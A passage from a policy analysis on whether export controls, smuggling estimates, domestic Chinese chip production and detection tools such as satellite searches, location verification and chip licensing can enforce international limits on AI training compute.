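The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records list the large orders as "not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

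The last three rows of the table come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed people and, for Beijing's ceiling, on the publication The Information. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with "very few" shipments in July, unless most moved later. If five companies received 10,000 each, deliveries would be about 6% of what Washington approved.

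Beijing held back many of these chips to reduce reliance on American technology. The two governments also set conflicting conditions. American regulators required buyers to use the H200s only inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

The low number of deliveries is therefore a poor measure of how well licences limit a buyer. Beijing could release the Hong Kong stock by an administrative decision, which would add nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled up to the end of 2025. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Buyers can compensate for a limit on each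 chip's performance by buying more chips.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its yearly medians are about 160,000 for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which do not add up exactly to the total. The central estimate is about a third of all AI computing capacity in China and about 3% of the world's.

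In a typical scheme, a company outside China orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and passes them to brokers who send them to China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through such a company, which allegedly had no room to store or use most of what it bought. Selling the chips is legal once they are in China, so brokers there can advertise for customers.

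Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated reports and for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that investigators and journalists had found a quarter of the chips. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and were a quarter of the total, smugglers brought in 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if they were a tenth of it, and under 190,000 if they were 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its central value partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

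The list of allegations also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000), which together make up nearly 90% of the total. No court has established either figure. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that only some of the Supermicro servers reached China and that the true number for Megaspeed could be zero.

The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in 2024, between about 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold per year, between 204 and 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export-side method. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates and acknowledges that this narrows the range. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates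 are unrelated, but some of the same cases appear in both.

Other studies give similar totals, although they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI based its own market model on the same work.

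Customs records are separate evidence that chips may have been smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the value in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to some 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap could have causes other than smuggling, but it suggests that this route alone may have carried more than a quarter of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate.

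Prosecutors have proved much less. In the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling, and Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100s to it based on the plea deal. That is less than 0.3% of the central estimate, but enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 180 days.

Investigators often learn about shipments only after the chips have arrived. Catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales, which improves the estimates but recovers few chips. Inspections before delivery can also fail. A broker who called himself William told reporters about a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch AI includes his 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. At the July hearing, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more for BIS, according to Legis1, a service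 that covers Congress.

It is unclear whether smuggling has grown or shrunk since 2025. Authorities broke up several large operations, which may have cut the supply. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. A smaller supply could explain the increase, but so could demand for AI computing, which was also rising fast.

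### Renting chips abroad

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad before the November 2026 rule on remote access. In a letter reported by the news site MeriTalk, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell rental from smuggling. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI draws on, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Chinese customers could lawfully have rented many of the chips that stayed. An inspector therefore had to establish who was using the chips as well as where they were, and a full data centre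 would have shown only their location.

Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The source called such prepayments common in the industry. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 240,000 H100s for a year, more than enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP if the chips formed one network. The true number could be much smaller, since the price is a guess and the contracts may last several years.

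The United States was slow to act against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. BIS did not add Megaspeed and Apex to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, about two weeks after news reports linked a former Megaspeed executive to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. China calls the spying accusations groundless. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

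Even then, the listing's reach was open to dispute. Chris McGuire, a former US official, noted that it lacked the usual footnote extending the ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that nobody may now lawfully export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever the chips come from.

A restricted state has less secure access to chips it rents than to chips it owns. The host government can order the data centre to cut off the customer, which leaves the state with no hardware to fall back on. The state keeps any model it has already trained, so the cut-off must come before a training run ends to keep the state from getting that model.

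### Home production

Epoch AI's study of Huawei gives a central estimate of about 800,000 Ascend chips made in 2025 and about 1.5 million in 2026. Each chip is weak by current standards, so the 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Several other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Baidu, also design AI chips, so national output is somewhat higher.

Much of this production has depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found compute dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on what Chinese memory makers can produce and smugglers can bring in.

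Memory is now the tightest constraint. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the memory each chip uses:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory other than HBM, available from Chinese makers | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 750,000 chips with slower memory are better suited to processing a user's input, one stage of running a model, than to work that moves a lot of data. Only 240,000 of the chips have HBM and rely wholly on domestic memory. CXMT, the main Chinese HBM maker, is projected to expand from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone.

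Compute dies are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip fabricator, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But it has other customers, and without enough memory most of those dies would be useless for training.

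Lithography controls affect the quality of the dies more than their number. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

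An earlier Huawei chip showed the same weakness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the original Ascend 910 with the 910B, which Huawei redesigned for production at SMIC. It found that hardware improvements accounted for only 75% of the advertised gain, and that Huawei had switched off some of the 910B's cores, probably because of manufacturing defects or limited capacity.

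Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its data centre at Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. At 40% of peak speed, the present site would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just under a year. It is doubtful whether Huawei's Ascend chips can sustain that speed in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

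### How quickly an existing stock shrinks

If a share *d* of a state's chips fails or becomes too inefficient to run each year, then

next year's stock = (1 − *d*) × this year's stock + inflow.

Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents and loses 15% of them a year. With no new chips, it would have 850,000 after one year. If 300,000 arrived during that year, it would have 1,150,000.

| Years | No inflow | 300,000 a year |
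|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 850,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 5 | 444,000 | 1,556,000 |
| 10 | 197,000 | 1,803,000 |
| Long run | 0 | 2,000,000 |

In the long run, the stock approaches the annual inflow divided by *d*, here 300,000 ÷ 0.15 = 2 million chips. Even a permanent embargo that lets in 300,000 chips a year would therefore allow the stock to double.

The 15% loss rate is an assumption that implies an average life of 6.7 years, longer than the 3.9 years a leading chip typically stays in use for frontier models. A 25% loss rate would match that shorter period more closely and would lower the long-run stock to 1.2 million, still more than the state had at the start. But the rate could also be below 15%, because a state under embargo has good reason to keep old chips running after a well-supplied company would have replaced them.

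China's actual stock was larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production, and smuggling probably raised this to about 1.9 million. At an annual loss rate of 15%, the stock would shrink only if total new supply stayed below 285,000 a year. Smuggling alone exceeded that threshold in 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Huawei's output for 2026 is three times the threshold, so the stock would rise to about 2.5 million by the end of that year even with no imported chips.

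### Which training limits survive the leaks

By the same equation, a state's long-run stock stays below the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run only if enforcers hold the yearly inflow to 15% of that number.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s for a 180-day run | Largest tolerable inflow per year | Years for a full embargo to shrink 1 million chips to that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 24 | 54 |
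| 10^25 | 1,600 | 240 | 40 |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 24,000 | 11 |

No export control could hold smuggling to 24 or even 240 chips a year. Ordinary orders on the Chinese black market are already large enough for the smaller training runs. One vendor told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Once a state has a smuggling trade like this, limits of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP cannot be enforced by keeping chips out. Enforcement would have to rely on inspecting the chips inside the country or punishing the training run.

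The limit of 10^27 is harder to judge. China has enough smuggled chips in total to exceed it, since even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than the 160,000 that a run needs. But smuggled chips arrive in small lots of different models, and most go to separate buyers who are already using them. A government would have to gather them in one place and connect them. A site with 160,000 H100s would draw 160 megawatts, and less efficient Ascend chips would need more than twice that. Outsiders would probably notice a site of that size, since Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

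A smaller country would find it much harder to reach 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a protected state obtained 2,000 H100s a year, slightly more than Hao Global shipped, and lost 15% of its stock annually. It would never have more than about 13,300 chips. With all of them running at the speed assumed earlier, it would need almost six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 22 days to reach 10^25. Denying chips to such a state could therefore enforce the highest limit, unless its patron sent it tens of thousands of chips or rented it a large cluster.

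### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a market it could not have won on its own. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Tom's Hardware reports the criticism that American policy has "already largely backfired". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but some American officials came to share part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they approved the H200 because they believed that access to a good, slightly old chip would slow China's drive for independence while newer models stayed restricted.

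Later events count against that plan. Licence applications for 3.4 million chips and black-market prices show that Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. A government set on self-sufficiency can create a protected market for its own industry, with or without foreign export controls. Critics could answer that the controls convinced Beijing to seek self-sufficiency. If so, lifting them in 2025 came too late to test the argument, and nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed without them.

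In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, defends the controls. It argues that China's shortage will get worse as demand for computing grows, and that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more capacity than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's production estimates support that comparison, but not CFR's claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

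Both sides may be right about different controls. A ban on finished chips raises demand for Huawei's products, which brings Huawei revenue and more users. Controls on memory and lithography machines limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. As long as memory is the bottleneck, Huawei cannot make many more chips to meet the extra demand, so these controls probably slow China by more than the ban on chips speeds it up.

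The balance could change as memory production grows and Huawei's software improves. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults and help Huawei fix them, and the better software then attracts more developers. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, because developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports more progress, with Chinese-made chips already running popular models and beginning to train some.

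Most of this dispute concerns China's position relative to the United States, but a limit on training depends on absolute numbers. Huawei can fall further behind Nvidia and still make enough chips for a run that an embargo was meant to prevent. With Chinese HBM, Huawei could make 240,000 chips in 2026, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is fewer than a 180-day run of 10^27 FLOP requires. By 2028, Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output but six times the number needed for that run. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, enough for at least 75 such runs at once.

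## Finding hidden chips and controlling known ones

When an embargo cannot enforce a training limit, other governments have to find the chips a state already has or control how their owner uses them. A government breaking the limit has good reason to refuse help, so the usefulness of each technical measure depends on whose consent it needs.

| Whose consent | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
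| Nobody's | Satellites, public and leaked records, informants, signals intelligence | Small clusters look like ordinary buildings |
| The host state's | Inspectors, electricity records, overflights | The host can refuse, or agree and later withdraw |
| The chip maker's | Location checks, licences and shut-off functions built into the chip | No effect on other makers' chips |

### How small a cluster can hide

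Koopmanschap and Barten, whose *How to Catch a GPU* appeared in July 2026, divide the technical work into three sub-problems:

- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites
- making sure that monitored sites do no forbidden work
- finding the chips that are already somewhere else

They expect that as training limits fall, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of chips that inspectors already know about. Monitoring works much the same for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, but smaller clusters are harder to find because they give off weaker signals and could be in many more buildings.

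Satellite searches rely mainly on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site would look odd. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

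| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | May well escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

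The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open-source analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest site a satellite could find, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Detection could also be harder than the analysis suggests, because success with ordinary data centres is weak evidence that the program could find disguised ones, and a search of a whole country would have to deal with false alarms.

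### What a hidden cluster could train

The seriousness of these blind spots depends on the training limit. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, clusters of the four sizes would reach the proposed limits in these times:

| H100s | FLOP in 180 days | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
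| 1,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 6 × 10^23 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would break a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP within a month but would take far too long to reach 10^27. A violator would need a site of 100,000 chips or more to reach 10^27 within a year, so satellites could do much of the checking for that limit. They are of little help with the lower limits, which a state could break with a cluster that resembles a supermarket from above.

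A violator could also spread a large run across several sites. Ten hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each would match one cluster of 100,000 if their owner could link them well enough, although each extra site needs more staff and adds another chance of a leak. Better chips will also make the search harder. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt as an H100, a 10-megawatt site can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve.

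### Records and informants

Sales records and company documents can reveal chips that satellites miss, but they are more useful for finding out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres, which is based on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

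Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is too loose to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days, six times the highest proposed limit. Smuggled chips are among the hardest to trace, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that China alone has several hundred thousand of them.

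People who work with hidden chips can also report them. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information brings in and require BIS to open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days.

This could work well against commercial smugglers, because many of their employees and brokers would have information to sell. It would do less to expose a government's secret cluster. The United States could not easily fine the foreign government, so there might be no reward, and an American ban on retaliation would not protect someone who worked at a foreign military site. MIRI's draft agreement offers asylum, which suits that person better.

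### How air measurements exposed banned CFC-11

The best precedent for detection without consent is from the Montreal Protocol, which required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster after that, as old foam and refrigerators leaked less of it. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. The researchers calculated that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, and their measurements pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

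Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used air samples from stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where China could not block measurements. The CFC-11 concentration rose sharply when air arrived from certain directions, and they used weather models to trace where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

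The air samples could be used to trace emissions to provinces but not to factories. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. China argued that the illegal production it had found could not explain the whole increase, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. Later measurements showed that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019. The other parties pressed China for information but did not impose trade penalties.

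The case shows that outsiders can uncover a breach in a country that has a veto elsewhere, and that publishing the evidence can be enough to end it. But conditions were favourable, because the violators were private companies breaking Chinese law and the central government gained little by protecting them. If a government were running its own secret training programme, that government would have to be willing to shut the programme down.

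Detection was also slow. The first paper appeared about five years after emissions rose, which was acceptable for a gas that damages the ozone layer over decades. In five years, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about sixty training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Data centres are also harder to identify by what they release, because many other buildings give off heat too, while CFC-11 has no natural source.

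### What the host state can refuse

Aircraft can photograph a building from an angle and in much finer detail than satellites can, but only from the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them. Ground sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment, which would help with an underground site, but they must be close to it, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

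Electricity records would reveal buildings that draw a large, steady load. The list of candidates is manageable at 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Investigators would also have to check smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A cluster of 100 chips would draw about 0.1 megawatts, a load similar to that of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Both searches depend on utilities handing over their records, and may miss owners who generate power on site.

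Even with the records, a high load does not prove that a site is training AI. Ansari notes that climate simulations and other scientific computing can look similar, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Inspectors with access to a data centre could do much better. They could, for example, use software to classify its work from readings of power, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in recognising AI training across ten types of model, but in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work. If such software also mistook 5% of other jobs for training, checking 1,000 of them would raise about 50 false alarms.

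For known sites, Koopmanschap and Barten combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. They expect this to be technically sufficient because, if doubts remain, the operator can cut power to the whole building. But the host government can expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, where this problem would be greatest.

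### Checking where a chip is

A function built into a chip stays with the chip, so the host does not have to admit inspectors. The simplest such function to introduce is location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

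Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 kilometres if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, and delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in any Chinese province.

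The check gives only a rough location. It cannot tell a chip in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia, because normal network delays are longer than the difference in travel time. A late reply may mean only that the connection is slow, and no reply may mean that someone has unplugged the chip. The method also assumes that the owner cannot copy the key or alter the software, which is less likely to hold for a government with a laboratory than for a commercial buyer.

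Location verification is already in limited use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's position from operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on their servers and that sends readings to an Nvidia service. It works on Nvidia's Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the newer two, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

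On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The company will also visit customers after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance.

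The new requirement should make it harder for a data centre to pass on its chips unnoticed, because the chips would stop reporting from the approved site. Buyers who already have smuggled chips have no reason to install the software. The requirement also would not expose a restricted company renting a chip that has never moved.

Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the same article that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, although Bloomberg had earlier found that about 50,000 were unaccounted for. Under an international agreement, other governments would need a way to check such a claim without relying on the seller.

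### Licences that expire and chips that switch off

Location verification only detects a breach, whereas offline licensing could prevent one. Each chip would need a digitally signed licence that allowed a set amount of calculation. The chip would count its own operations and stop, or slow down sharply, when the allowance ran out. The owner could load a new licence from a storage device, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

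Remote disablement means switching off a chip by sending it a command, which an owner could avoid by disconnecting the machine. A licence is harder to evade this way because the chip stops unless someone renews its permission. As with the snapback clause on Iran, the penalty follows if nobody acts, so once the function is in the chip, no council has to vote to stop a violator.

The size of the allowance determines how much computation a cluster can do after a breach is discovered. In 30 days, an H100 at the assumed speed performs about 10^21 FLOP. If the licensing authority issued a month's allowance and discovered a breach the next day, a cluster of 10,000 chips could still pass 10^25 FLOP before its licences ran out. To keep the same cluster below 10^24, the authority would have to renew licences every two days. Monthly licences would be adequate for a limit of 10^27, since even 160,000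 chips would perform only about a sixth of that in a month.

Someone must also decide who can sign the licences. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could stop a suspicious cluster in the other's territory by refusing to sign. It could also shut down hospitals and banks there that relied on AI, perhaps during an unrelated dispute over tariffs. If only the United States could sign, other countries would depend on American goodwill to keep using chips they had bought. Both arrangements would be hard to accept, so the lack of a vote is less of an advantage than it first appears.

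The technology is also immature. Ansari classes on-chip operation counting as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. One design would add up to 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Another would put a separate supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but may slow the chip.

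Engineers could also adapt the H100's existing performance counters. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest, because the counters are meant for finding faults and the owner can access them through the chip's own software.

A government that holds a chip for years has the time and skilled engineers to attack any of these protections. Ansari therefore argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, rather than impossible. This is realistic for a chip that inspectors can visit. In a state that has expelled them, nobody could check the seal, and the only evidence of tampering might be that the chip had stopped reporting.

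### China's questions about the H20

China has already treated the possibility of such functions as a reason to distrust American chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company. It asked Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and to supply documents. The agency said that American lawmakers had called for location tracking and that American AI experts had claimed Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology was mature.

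Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips did not have kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

It is hard to know how much the security concern contributed to that decision, because Beijing also wanted to promote domestic chips and later held back the H200 for that reason. Hidden controls would have been a convenient argument even if officials did not believe the chips had them. For enforcement, the motive matters less than the risk that buyers who fear remote control could turn to a supplier outside the coalition, if there is one. Countries without such a supplier would have to accept the functions or do without the chips.

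### The Chip Security Act

The American lawmakers' proposal that China cited was the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the vote was 42 to 0.

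The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose approval its backers needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott gave his approval on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

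The most detailed guide to what the law may require is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The department could choose among:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
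- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks through a trusted server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

The text states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a function that restricts a chip to one area, or physical changes to the hardware. It would therefore support location verification but not licensing or remote disablement. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign chip makers, but only after finding that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem.

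*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee's version of the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the original bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. Stronger ones might now take about four years.

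The bill became weaker in another way between March and June. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, required a rule making companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this duty but does not have to. Without it, BIS might not learn that a chip had stopped responding, which is the main warning that location verification provides.

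In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Two weeks later, it decided to make tracking compulsory for some customers, which supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate.

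### Chips beyond the coalition's reach

The United States cannot require Huawei to build these functions into its chips. China could agree to add them, but other governments would then have to inspect Chinese designs and factories to confirm that it had, which would again require China's consent.

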